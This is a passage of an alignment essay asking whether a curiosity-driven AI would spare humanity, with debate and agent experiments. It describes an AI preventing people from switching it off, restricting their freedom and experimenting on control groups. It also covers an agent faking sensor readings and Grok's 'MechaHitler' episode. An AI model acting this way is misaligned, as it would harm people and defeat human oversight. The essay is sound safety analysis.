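Musk usually compares people with rocks. Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks and still less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would add little, since an AI needs variety as well as numbers. Patel pointed out that an AI could build a million different kinds of robot. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and adds that one has to compare people with every possible alternative, including things nobody has built yet.

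Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares generalize this objection in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that present-day people will not come anywhere near the maximum of any concrete measure of "truth" that an AI might maximize. They compare this with an AI that loves symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something far more symmetrical.

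The most specific example responds to Schmidhuber's proposal for an AI whose only goal is to find simple explanations for what it observes. *Taking the AI's Perspective* suggests that such an AI could build huge numbers of devices that each turn a short "seed" into complicated output and then reveal the seed. Every device would supply a puzzle and its simple solution, much faster than human scientists and artists could. Yudkowsky raised this example with Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009.

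The devices would be much less useful to a knowledge-seeking agent. If it chose the seed itself, it would already know the output, and if it tossed coins for the seed, the output would teach it no more than any other noise. The same reasoning answers Alexander's worry that a curious AI might replace people with random noise because noise is more complex. But it also makes people less valuable to the agent, because much of what makes their lives hard to predict, such as who meets whom on a train, may be noise to it.

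Besides the devices, unexplored physics also competes with people for the AI's interest, and Alexander jokes that the AI would take Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator. Schmidhuber's own candidate is other AIs. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said they would be the most interesting sources of information in the long run.

Musk's better reply is that even if an AI could learn more from something else, it might not need to remove people to do so. Schmidhuber notes in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. Suppose an AI can collect all the rest, and the number of observations it makes is proportional to its energy. By the logarithmic formula from Bialek and colleagues, if the AI is studying something with a million unknown parameters, it loses about 0.0007 bits by giving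 up a billionth of its observations. Diminishing returns left the forest exposed, but here they help people, because they make Earth's resources less valuable to an AI that already has plenty.

People would therefore be worth keeping if they offered the AI even a thousandth of a bit that it couldn't get elsewhere. This is a serious point in Musk's favor, and pointing out that people are inefficient doesn't answer it. But the argument holds only if the AI already has the rest of the sun's light or is patient enough to wait for it. If the AI's horizon ended while it was still confined to Earth, leaving half the planet's energy to people would halve its observations, a loss of 500,000 bits.

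People might also switch the AI off. If it expected to learn another million bits and saw a one-in-a-thousand chance that people would stop it for good, it would lose 1,000 bits in expectation by leaving them able to do so. That is more than a million times its loss from giving up the sunlight. Mowshowitz complains that Musk never deals with "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The AI could remove the danger without killing anyone, by making sure people could not interfere. Musk expects people to lose control in any case, so this may be compatible with his hope that they survive, but it gives the AI a reason to limit their freedom.

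### Is it best to study people alive and free?

Alexander's shortest reply is that scientists' curiosity rarely helps fruit flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them to see how they react.

An AI can learn things from a control group that it would miss by observing free people. Suppose it knows that hungry towns see more fighting, and thinks it equally likely that hunger causes fights or that fights ruin harvests. If both explanations predict the same pattern in towns left alone, the AI can't learn which is right by watching. If it takes food from a random half of the towns, fighting there should increase only if hunger causes fights, so the AI can gain up to 1 bit of information. Giving half the towns extra food might teach it just as much, but would use more food, and information gain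 gives the AI no reason to choose the kinder experiment.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion from the example of chickens. People keep chickens alive because there is no cheaper source of eggs, but they breed the birds to lay faster and house them in cramped conditions. Some farms treat their chickens better because some people care about the chickens as well as the eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would look after people only if it cared about them to some degree for their own sake.

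A defender of the argument can reply that captivity spoils the evidence. You can't learn how free people behave by studying captive people, just as a biologist can't learn how wild wolves hunt by watching them in a zoo. That is true, so an AI with open questions about free societies would have a reason to leave at least one alone, but it would have the same kind of reason to maintain a tyranny or a famine if it had open questions about those.

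Alexander predicts that a curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals and run simulations, many of them crude, to learn general principles. The theory's ideal agent has unlimited computing power, so it could work out everything that followed from the scans without running simulations. A real AI would have to run them. Neither would need the originals once the scans contained everything about them relevant to its questions. Nobody knows whether such scans are possible, so this premise depends partly on technology.

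### Does the interest last?

Schmidhuber rejects the premise that the information never runs out. He told Lex Fridman that AIs would be fascinated by life at first but lose interest once they understood it, as anybody does with things they understand. Alexander describes scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, saw what happened, and went back to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown. He suspects that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find a race of intelligent lizards more interesting.

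The best answer for Musk's side is that human culture keeps changing, unlike a catalogued garden. People will go on inventing religions, sports and scientific theories after the AI begins its study, and each invention changes what the next generation will do. Language is one of the cases where Bialek and colleagues saw hints that information keeps growing quickly. Musk appeals to something like this when he says that an AI would want to see how humanity develops.

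But an AI that understood how musical fashions change might learn as little from next year's songs as from next year's weather, even though it had never heard them. To stay interesting to such an AI, human culture would have to keep changing in ways that revealed something new about how it works. It may do so for a very long time, but nobody has shown that it will do so forever. If AIs develop their own cultures, those will also compete with human culture as a source of novelty.

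A second answer is that a lost civilization cannot be rebuilt from its records. In the December interview, Musk gave the example of Rome. The knowledge of how to build its great aqueducts was lost, and by his account Europe needed about 500 years to overtake Roman technology. Records also tend to contain answers only to the questions their makers thought to ask. In a 2025 interview published by Singju Post, Musk said that the most important questions are probably the ones "we don't even know to ask". He was talking about the meaning of life, but the remark suggests a good reason for an AI not to destroy anything it cannot replace.

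Irreplaceability is a strong reason for the AI to keep people if they are harmless, but a weak one if they can defend themselves. If the AI would lose 0.0007 bits by keeping people, and would gain 100 bits from some future question that only living people can answer, it should keep them if it sees more than 7 chances in a million that such a question will come up. If people could also switch it off, with an expected loss of 1,000 bits, the same question would not be enough to save them even if it were certain to come up.

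Musk's response to the lesson of Rome's fall was to make backups. He had a copy of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, etched on a glass storage medium, put in the Tesla that now orbits the sun, and he wants to store human knowledge on the Moon and Mars. The better these backups are, the less an AI would lose if the people who made them died. Musk also argues that people should remain as a safety net, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. A knowledge-seeker counts only what it learns itself, so it would value people as a safety net only if they were likely to repair or restart it.

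### Survival, civilization and a good life

The argument might secure three different things: that some people survive, that humanity as a whole survives, or that people live well.

The argument that a curious AI would spare people because they are interesting is strongest as a case for the survival of some people. Keeping a few alive would take few resources for an AI with access to space, and it might one day learn something from them that it couldn't learn from any record. Patel remarked to Musk that humans, in trying to understand the universe, have not expanded the territory of chimpanzees. Musk came close to describing this outcome when he answered that people could exterminate all chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. Patel then asked whether that was the best case for humans. Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilization and that he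 would tell it to, which suggests he isn't relying on its curiosity alone.

For humanity as a whole to survive, the AI would need a reason to keep billions of people when millions might do. By the logarithmic formula, an AI starting from scratch would learn about 70 per cent as much from observing 8 million people once each as from observing 8 billion once each. But sampling doesn't work for every question. There is only one world economy, and an AI couldn't learn how 8 billion people trade with each other from a reserve of 8 million. As long as it had open questions of that kind, it would have a reason to keep all of humanity going.

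None of this gives the AI a reason to make people's lives good. In the December interview, Musk compared a superintelligence observing human wars and alliances to people watching chimpanzee troops attack each other and make peace a few days later, and said that we just take notes. A knowledge-seeker would behave much like that, which would be bad for anyone caught in the war. Mowshowitz doubts that people would enjoy living in a world an AI had arranged to be as interesting as possible to itself. The protected zones for chimpanzees offer little reassurance either, because many of the people who defend them care about chimpanzees for their own sake, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that this kind of care is missing.

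People might be better off if the AI lost interest in them early, which is close to what Schmidhuber expects. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares people's future position to that of ants, which we mostly ignore and which still weigh about as much in total as all humans. An AI that had gone to the asteroid belt and forgotten about Earth would not experiment on anyone. But Schmidhuber admits that people have accidentally exterminated many species, and an AI that had lost interest would have no reason to be careful. He also doesn't expect every AI to be curious. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says users will give AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones.

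### Is any deployed AI curious in this sense?

Musk uses "curious" loosely, along with "truth-seeking" and "understanding the universe", rather than to mean "maximizing information gain". An AI could fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, it could be truth-seeking in the sense of saying only what is correct, yet never look for anything new. An AI that wanted to be right about as much as possible might prefer a simpler world, just as the prediction-seeker chose the sealed cell. Mowshowitz notes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Alexander describes an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and therefore empties it. A knowledge-seeker is not rewarded for simplifying the world in this way, because its score depends on what it learns rather than how much it knows at the end.

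Truth-seeking does not guarantee good aims or honesty. Patel pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, and that an AI could be right about physics while lying to people about what it had done. Musk answered that those physicists could not escape the systems they were in, and that people already deceive each other all the time.

Musk's public statements about training Grok do not describe a knowledge-seeker. He told Patel that reinforcement learning would increasingly be "RL against reality", in which a design earns reward if it works when tested against the laws of physics. That rewards success, so an AI whose rocket already flies earns no more reward by learning more. Hetzner describes a progression from next-token prediction in Grok 2 to a focus on reasoning in Grok 4. *'It will inherit your thoughts'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Musk told SpaceX employees in August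 2026 that they would be Grok's "parents", since it was training on company data. None of these accounts mentions a reward for information gain, so they give no evidence that Grok, the model most closely tied to the argument, has one.

Grok's behavior also shows that instructing a model to seek the truth is not enough to make it do so. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked Jews. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares connect this with an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. They also quote Musk's complaint that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". One chatbot's failure doesn't prove that nobody could build a truth-seeking AI.

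Rewarding curiosity directly might not be enough either. Alexander imagines developers who reward an AI whenever it acts curious, until it explores lost Mayan cities and the moons of Neptune and passes every test they can think of. It might still have learned to be curious only about things that already exist. Such an AI could forbid people to have children, because it would not be curious about what those children might do, and they would only complicate the world.

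## What have curious agents done in experiments?

Researchers have so far run knowledge-seeking agents only in small artificial worlds. In their 2013 paper, Orseau and colleagues tested KL-KSA in "a variety of toy experiments" and report that it behaved as their theory predicted. More detailed results come from the gridworlds in Aslanides's thesis and in the survey that followed it, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

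### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

The experiments take place in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and can step in four directions or stand still. It sees only which of the four neighboring tiles are walls. One tile contains a dispenser that gives the agent 100 points, three times in four, when the agent stands on it. Until it gives points, the dispenser looks like any empty tile.

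Aslanides tried two hypothesis classes. With the small class, the agent knows the map and is unsure only where the dispenser is. It has 100 hypotheses, so it can learn at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. With the large class, the agent doesn't know the map and holds a separate belief about each tile, so finding one dispenser doesn't rule out others.

The thesis compares the information-gain agent with two older designs, Square and Shannon, which seek percepts to which their mixture assigns low probability. Each agent ran 50 times for 200 steps, with a horizon of six steps and a discount factor of 0.99. The table gives the average share of reachable tiles that each agent visited, plus or minus one standard deviation.

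| Agent | Small class | Large class |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2 ± 20.6% | 98.8 ± 0.9% |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4% | 86.9 ± 7.8% |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6% | 72.7 ± 10.0% |

With the small class, the scores depend heavily on luck. Once the dispenser gives a reward, 99 hypotheses drop to zero probability and the information-gain agent has nothing left to learn. It then values every action at zero and chooses at random. If it happens to find the dispenser early, it may leave much of the maze unseen. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the information-gain reward always fades to zero as an agent learns how its world works.

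The maze contained nothing breakable, but if a tile had held a vase, the wandering agent would have had no reason to avoid it.

With the large class, the agent keeps exploring after it finds the dispenser. In one run that the survey illustrates, the agent had found the dispenser by step 172 but ignored it, and by step 440 it had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze. Standing on the dispenser between those two steps would have earned about 20,000 points. The agent disregarded something that another agent would have wanted, but it destroyed nothing and left the dispenser as good as it was at the start.

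The maze also has no traps, because the agent can always retrace its steps. The agent plans only six steps ahead, so it would not have foreseen a trap seven steps away. Planning further ahead takes more computation, because the agent has to work out how each imagined percept would change its beliefs. In the worst case, this work grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, five actions and 600 simulated futures, that is on the order of 180 million operations per move, a hundred times as many as a reward-seeker needs.

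Aslanides built one world with something like a learning trap, but tested only the reward-seeker in it. A special tile, like Ring and Orseau's delusion box, makes every percept show the highest possible reward. The reward-seeker explored normally until it was within six steps of the tile, then went straight to it. A knowledge-seeker that stepped on the tile before finding the dispenser could never learn where the dispenser was, because only the reward distinguishes a dispenser from an empty tile, and every tile would seem to give the maximum. The theory predicts that a knowledge-seeker would stay off the tile until it had found the dispenser, and the existing software could test this with few changes.

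In another demonstration, the reward-seeker starts out nearly sure that the tiles around it are traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It loses only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner, so it waits there for the whole run, although the maze is harmless. Aslanides again did not run the knowledge-seeker, so the demonstration does not show whether that agent would eventually step out, as the theory predicts.

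### Noise that stops learning

In the noise experiment mentioned earlier, Aslanides put a tile that emits random signals next to the starting corner. The entropy-seeking agents, Square and Shannon, stayed beside it and stopped exploring.

Suppose the tile emits one of 1,024 equally likely signals at each step. Each signal carries 10 bits of surprise, no matter how many the agent has already seen. The four wall sensors can provide at most 4 bits per step on average, and less as the agent learns the maze. An agent that maximizes surprise therefore stays at the tile permanently.

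But one step would take it back into the maze, where it could still learn the 6.6 bits, so its remaining learnable information is as high as before. If someone replaced its objective with information gain, it would start learning again on the next move. The same change would not help an agent in a sealed cell, because no plan would get it out.

But the delay can become a permanent loss if the agent's time is limited. If an agent has 200 steps to live and needs 150 to explore the maze, it can watch the noise for 50 steps and still explore all of it. After that, each step it spends watching may prevent it from ever learning something.

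Noise can also lead curious agents to high reward by accident. With the small class, once Square and Shannon had found the dispenser, its irregular rewards were the only unpredictable thing left, so they stayed on it indefinitely and collected more reward than the agent that was seeking reward. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-seeking agent did so badly, and giving its planner more than three times as many simulations did not help. The scores alone might have given the false impression that Square and Shannon were seeking reward.

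The same weakness appears in agents with neural networks. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a virtual maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent earned a reward for reaching the last room and a bonus for whatever it failed to predict. The television slowed its learning drastically, but in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, which a real trap would have made impossible.

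Information gain avoids the problem in principle, but it is hard to compute for large networks. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes such methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale to Atari games or robots. *CIG* (2026) estimates information gain with an ensemble, a group of models whose disagreement indicates how much there is still to learn. It had the best overall score across twelve tasks and continued to perform well on every task with a noisy television, where scores fell sharply for methods that count visits or maximize entropy.

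*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) tests agents in two 10 × 10 grids, one with butterflies to catch and one with a maze to escape. An agent rewarded for prediction errors chases the butterflies' random movements. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise does well with the butterflies but may stand still in the maze. Neither grid is a trap, and each run ends after 100 steps.

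### Games in which death is boring

Burda and colleagues' main experiment covered 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received no score, only a reward for prediction error, which measured how badly a network predicted some features of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action.

The agents also received no signal that a game had ended, because such a signal can give away what the designers want. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent can score well when its only reward is one point for each step it stays alive. If its rewards are negative instead, it tries to end the game as quickly as possible, as expected from Martin and colleagues' theorem about death. Without the signal, death was just another change of screen, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

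A curious agent playing Breakout learned to keep the ball in play. Losing the last life restores the full wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well, while the half-broken walls later in the game are more varied.

This resembles the knowledge-seeker's refusal to enter a sealed cell, except that a restart doesn't permanently cut the agent off from anything. An agent that dies 500 steps into a game can replay those steps and continue. It loses time, but if it has plenty left, it can still learn almost as much as it could have before dying.

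A discounting agent may treat a setback almost the same as a trap. With a discount factor of 0.99, anything more than 500 steps away counts for less than 0.7 per cent of its full value, so replaying 500 familiar steps is worth little more to the agent than never seeing anything new again. Its behavior would therefore not show whether it could tell the two apart. If each death had restarted the game in an unfamiliar level, the same agent might have learned to die on purpose.

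The agents also learned to avoid death from the experience of dying, typically while playing 128 copies of a game at once. An agent cannot practice this way with a real trap, and these experiments did not require the agents to foresee one.

The agents never saw the game score, so the score can stand in for external value. The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games with one way of choosing the features, and in 70 per cent with another. In Super Mario Bros. they got through more than eleven levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down.

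Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and score coincide in these games because people designed them. A designer who wants players to keep going puts new things where the points are. Even so, curious agents did worse than random ones in some games. The results may not support Musk's hope that curiosity leads an AI to do what people want outside games, since a forest isn't designed so that what is good for the trees is also what an AI would find most surprising. The games also didn't test permanent losses, because every broken brick came back at the next restart.

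### Agents that keep their options open

Some agents avoid dead ends without wanting to learn anything. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, study agents that try to keep their future as varied as possible. At each step the agent collects

α · H(action) + β · H(next state)

where the first entropy measures how varied its own choices are and the second how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β are up to the designer, and later steps count for less.

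In an absorbing state, such as death, the agent has only one possible action and one possible result forever, so the entropies of its actions and results are both zero. Zero is the lowest value either entropy can have, so the agent avoids death for much the same reason that a knowledge-seeking agent avoids a sealed cell.

In one test, the agent moved among four rooms, each with food in a corner, and lost a unit of energy at every step. It roamed all four rooms when its energy was high and went directly to the food when its energy was low. An agent that moved at random starved before it had seen much. In another test, the same kind of agent played a mouse that lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it. The mouse went clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, while an agent rewarded only for survival went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time.

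However, this agent's motive never runs out. If it can always choose among nine actions, it collects log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, per step even in a world it knows completely. With α = 1, β = 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, a large enough garden is worth about 317 bits to it, no matter how much it already knows about the garden. It would therefore not object to being locked in, whereas a knowledge-seeker with open questions would refuse.

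The agent's liking for variety also makes it vulnerable to noise if β is above zero. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) points out that such agents directly seek improbable actions that lead to improbable states. In the four rooms, agents with a higher β spent more time in a room that moved them about at random, while more farsighted agents spent less time there because they could not reliably get food. In another test, agents balanced a pole on a cart that responded unreliably to their pushes on half of the track. Agents that valued unpredictable results spent more time on that half, which could shorten their lives considerably. So these agents avoid death only when the variety they would lose by dying outweighs what the risk offers.

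The last of these experiments comes closest to a test of external value. The agent shares its space with a pet that moves at random, and the agent can use a lever to open or close a fence that confines only the pet. With β = 0, the agent treats the lever mainly as one more thing to do. It leaves the fence open only about half the time, and the pet spends most of the run on the side where it started. With β = 1, the fence is open nearly all the time and the pet roams freely.

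Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent values the pet's freedom only because the pet's position is part of the state whose unpredictability it values. A bouncing ball that moved the same way would be worth just as much to the agent. If a wolf were beyond the fence, the agent would have no reason to keep the pet in, unless the pet's death made the future less varied. A knowledge-seeker that already knew the odds of the pet's movements would gain nothing from either lever position. The harm of confining the pet is also reversible, because the agent can open the fence again.

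### Harm and irreversibility in recent experiments

Two recent projects each supply part of what a test would need. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares information gain with empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions control what happens next. The agents first explored without external reward, in worlds that were either harmless or contained lava and balls that took away points. They then performed tasks for reward.

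Agents driven by empowerment alone could not get through a narrow passage that the other agents got through. Agents that combined empowerment with information gain generally did at least as well as those with only one of the two. Agents driven by information gain had the most trouble in a world that was random but harmless.

During the first phase, the lava reduced a score that the agents were not trying to raise. To that extent, the score resembles external value. But a lower score destroys nothing outside the agent, so the experiment could not show whether a curious agent would permanently destroy something.

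*REVERSAL-BENCH* tests robots in worlds where some losses are permanent, but the robots learn for reward rather than from curiosity. It contains eight kinds of manipulation task in five physics engines, and a parameter from 0 to 1 sets how much of the world is irreversible. A separate program checks in simulation whether a robot could still get back from where it is. Each task also has a reversible twin with the same geometry, so that researchers can distinguish the effect of irreversibility from the difficulty of the task. As irreversibility increases, the robots' performance collapses because more of them get stuck for good. The results don't show whether an information-gain objective would have prevented this.

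How far an agent looks ahead also affects what it learns. *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration* (2025) tested four ways to learn how a chain of 100 states responds to control over 20 time periods. The experiment scored only what the agent learned about two of the states, so it would not have counted any damage the agent did. A method that simulated its plans in advance left the least uncertainty about those two states. A greedy method stopped reducing that uncertainty in the fifth period, when it left to visit the other states.

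### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments let an information-seeking agent permanently destroy something of value to others without giving up any information. Such an experiment could be based on the four doors in the hallway.

Suppose an agent can use a laboratory to learn the answers to four yes-or-no questions, each with even odds. A telescope, when available, answers a fifth with 90 per cent reliability, which adds 0.53 bits of information. The agent already knows everything about a garden and exactly what would happen if the garden burned. It has two options, only one of which spares the garden, and it cannot undo its choice. A separate program records whether the garden survives, but the agent never sees the record. The table shows the theoretical predictions for 50 runs of each choice.

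| If it spares the garden | If it burns the garden | Bits gained | Gardens left after 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed cell | Laboratory | 0 or 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory | Laboratory | 4 or 4 | About 25 |
| Laboratory | Laboratory and telescope | 4 or 4.53 | 0 |
| Laboratory and telescope | Laboratory | 4.53 or 4 | 50 |

In the second row, the tie must be broken at random and the two doors swapped between runs. Otherwise a quirk of the planner, such as a habit of choosing the left door, could be mistaken for concern for the garden or hostility to it. In the last row, the agent spares the garden for the sake of the telescope, so a surviving garden is little evidence by itself that the agent cares about it.

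Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The first would give each choice a reversible version, as in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, in which the cell has a working handle and the garden grows back. The second would repeat the second choice with one unanswered question in the garden, which the agent can reach from the laboratory if the garden survives. The agent should then spare the garden every time. If it answers that question before it has to choose, it should go back to sparing the garden about half the time.

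The test would take little computation. Five questions give 32 hypotheses. With four actions, a horizon of six steps and 600 simulated futures, the agent needs at most about 15 million operations per move, less than a tenth of the worst case in Aslanides's maze.

For an agent that calculates information gain exactly, the predictions follow from its definition, so the test would mainly check the software. The outcome is uncertain for agents that estimate information gain with neural networks, as in *CIG*. Their models might still disagree slightly about a garden they have watched for a long time, and that error could protect the garden. The models might equally disagree about what a burned garden looks like, and the agents might set fire to it to find out. To separate these effects, the experimenter would have to show the agents plenty of fires beforehand, then vary the information advantage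 of burning the garden in small steps and record how often they burn it.

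## What can be added so that the ignored losses count?

An information-gain objective has no term for the garden. Designers could add one, or they could keep the objective and limit which plans the agent may carry out. Either way, someone has to supply knowledge that the agent lacks, and the remedies differ mainly in what that knowledge is.

### Information as a means

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to value wild land that someone might permanently develop. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by Claude Henry introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, the value of the information one can gain by delaying an irreversible decision.

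Suppose a valley is worth 1 if its owner builds on it and either 0 or 3, with equal chances, if it stays wild. The owner will learn the wild valley's value before a second opportunity to build. Building now gives 1, and preserving the valley permanently gives 1.5 on average. But an owner who waits can build if the wild valley proves worthless and preserve it otherwise, which gives an average of (1 + 3) / 2 = 2.

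Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the gap between waiting in order to use the news and waiting without expecting any. If X is the worth of the wild valley, then

quasi-option value = E[ max(1, X) ] − max( 1, E[X] ) = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5

Here the owner would preserve the valley even without expecting news. If building were worth 1.7, comparing averages would favor building at once, since 1.7 is more than 1.5. Waiting for news would still be better, at (1.7 + 3) / 2 = 2.35, unless the delay reduced that value by more than 0.65.

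The owner values information only because it can change a decision. If the wild valley were worth either 2 or 4, the owner would preserve it in both cases, so the news would be worth nothing, though it would still provide 1 bit of information. If every figure in the original example were a million times larger, the quasi-option value would rise to 500,000, but the news would still provide 1 bit.

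An agent built on this principle counts the loss of the valley directly, but it counts a learning trap as a loss only if the missing knowledge would have improved a later decision. The eight bits in the laboratory are irrelevant to the garden, so an agent that valued only the garden would be indifferent between the laboratory and the sealed cell.

The OECD lists the chance to learn as a condition for quasi-option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If nobody could ever learn what the wild valley was worth, waiting would give 1.5 and the quasi-option value would be zero. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds.

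If the owner can learn only by building, a small experiment may be best. Suppose building on a tenth of the valley reveals what the rest is worth. The built part gives 0.1 and the rest gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average. The total is 1.9, more than preserving everything would give. So an owner who cares about the valley may still destroy part of it to learn, but stops when the knowledge is no longer worth the land. An agent that maximized information gain would build on the other nine-tenths too if that taught it slightly more.

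A positive quasi-option value doesn't always justify waiting. If building at once earned an extra 1.2 that a later start would miss, it would give 2.2 and beat waiting, even though the quasi-option value would still be 0.5. *Quasi-option value* (1987), the journal version of Fisher and Hanemann's note, attributes a dispute over whether the value can be negative to people confusing it with the net benefit of preservation. Better information doesn't always make people safer, either. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, proves that in some games with permanent failure, more precise information makes collapse more likely because it can trigger the destructive action.

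### Exploration tied to reward

Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, applies a similar idea to learning agents. For each hypothesis ν, take the plan π(ν) that would earn the most reward if ν were true. Then compare what that plan would earn under ν with the agent's current estimate of what it would earn. Exploration potential is the average gap:

EP = Σ w(ν) · | value of π(ν) under ν − agent's estimate of the value of π(ν) |

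Suppose a familiar lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and an untried one gives 1 in one world and 0 in another, with both worlds equally likely. In the first world, the untried lever is best, and the agent's estimate of its reward, 0.5, is off by 0.5. In the second, the familiar lever is best, and the agent's estimate is correct. The exploration potential is the average of the two errors, 0.25. If the untried lever gave either 0.4 or 0 instead, the familiar one would be best in both worlds and the exploration potential would be zero, even though pulling the untried lever once would still provide 1 bit of information.

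Leike's example has three equally informative slot machines with average payouts of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. An agent that maximizes information gain could soon tell that the third machine is bad but keeps playing it, and the number of plays grows in proportion to the time available. An agent guided by exploration potential concentrates on the other two machines.

Leike proves that an agent can learn to act optimally in the long run by driving its exploration potential to zero and then gradually switching to the plan it estimates to be best. The converse also holds if each possible world has one clearly best policy. But "optimal" again means optimal from the agent's current situation. In a sealed cell with a known, constant reward, every plan earns the same, so the agent's exploration potential is zero. An agent told only to lower its exploration potential as fast as possible could therefore lock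 itself in such a cell.

Exploration potential accounts for what others value only to the extent that the reward does. If the reward omits the garden, the agent may stop running useless experiments and still burn the garden during a useful one.

### A price on the garden

Leike notes that, in practice, researchers often add information gain to the reward as a bonus. The same formula can serve a curious agent whose designers want it to care about something else:

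score = information gain in bits + λ · external value

The weight λ sets how many bits one unit of external value is worth. The table applies it to three of the doors in the hallway, where the garden is worth 100 and the laboratory holds 8 bits.

| Door | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sealed cell, garden survives | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B: laboratory, garden burns | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D: laboratory, garden survives | 8 | 13 | 18 |

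Even a tiny positive λ breaks the tie between B and D in the garden's favor. The agent gives up the laboratory for the garden only if λ is above 0.08. The sum counts both kinds of loss, but it also lets the agent trade one for the other. With λ at 0.1, the agent spares the garden if burning it would give access to 8 bits, but burns it for 11 bits.

If the agent's prior has finite entropy, designers can rule out that trade by making the garden worth more bits than the agent could expect to learn. For an agent with a million bits of uncertainty, λ would have to exceed 10,000. The agent would then refuse to gain one bit if doing so had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of burning the garden. The gardeners might be happy with that, but an agent this cautious could learn very little near a garden.

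The designers also have to assign a numerical value to everything they want to protect. If they remember the garden but forget the pond, the agent will drain the pond to gain even a hundredth of a bit of information.

If the agent reads external value from a sensor, it can gain by faking the reading, as Ring and Orseau's reward agent does with the delusion box. The information term discourages this while the agent still has things to learn that a faked input would hide. After it has learned them, nothing in the formula discourages it from, say, putting a picture of a healthy garden in front of the sensor.

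### Limits that no amount of information can buy off

Under a hard limit, the agent may explore freely among plans that keep expected harm below a fixed level, but it may not choose any other plan, however informative. The algorithm in *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) works this way.

ActSafe learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions and estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are at each point. Before each episode, or practice run, it picks from a set of safe plans the one that explores where the predictions are most uncertain. In the practical version, a plan is safe if its expected cost stays within the limit even under the worst model that still fits the data. As the agent explores, it rules out the worst models, and more plans qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches from exploring to earning reward.

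In simulations with a pendulum and with a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking the limit. A version that planned with its average model instead of the worst one broke the limit, and so did an explorer that was not given one. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than either.

The proof that ActSafe will, with high probability, stay within its limit in every episode requires a lot of prior knowledge. The designers must supply a cost function that says how bad each state and action is, and at least one plan that is safe from the start. The environment must also respond smoothly to the agent's actions. In the tests where the agent saw through a camera, As and colleagues first gave it 200,000 steps of practice during which safety did not count. It then broke the limits much less than the methods they compared it with, but it still broke them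 sometimes. If the loss to avoid is a garden burning down, which can happen only once, the practice would have to take place somewhere else.

The proof also treats each episode separately, with the agent back at its starting point each time. Suppose the limit allows the agent to destroy 1 per cent of the original garden per episode. If nothing grows back, the agent can destroy the whole garden in 100 episodes without ever breaking the limit. A limit of exactly zero may be impossible to meet, because the proof assumes random noise that gives every outcome at least a tiny chance. To protect something irreplaceable, the designers would have to set one limit for the agent's whole life.

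A limit of this kind doesn't cover learning traps unless the designers include them in the cost, and resetting the agent after each episode hides these traps.

### Keeping options open

Costs and weights both require a list of what matters. An agent might be able to protect things without such a list by avoiding anything that closes off possibilities, but whether this works depends on whose possibilities count.

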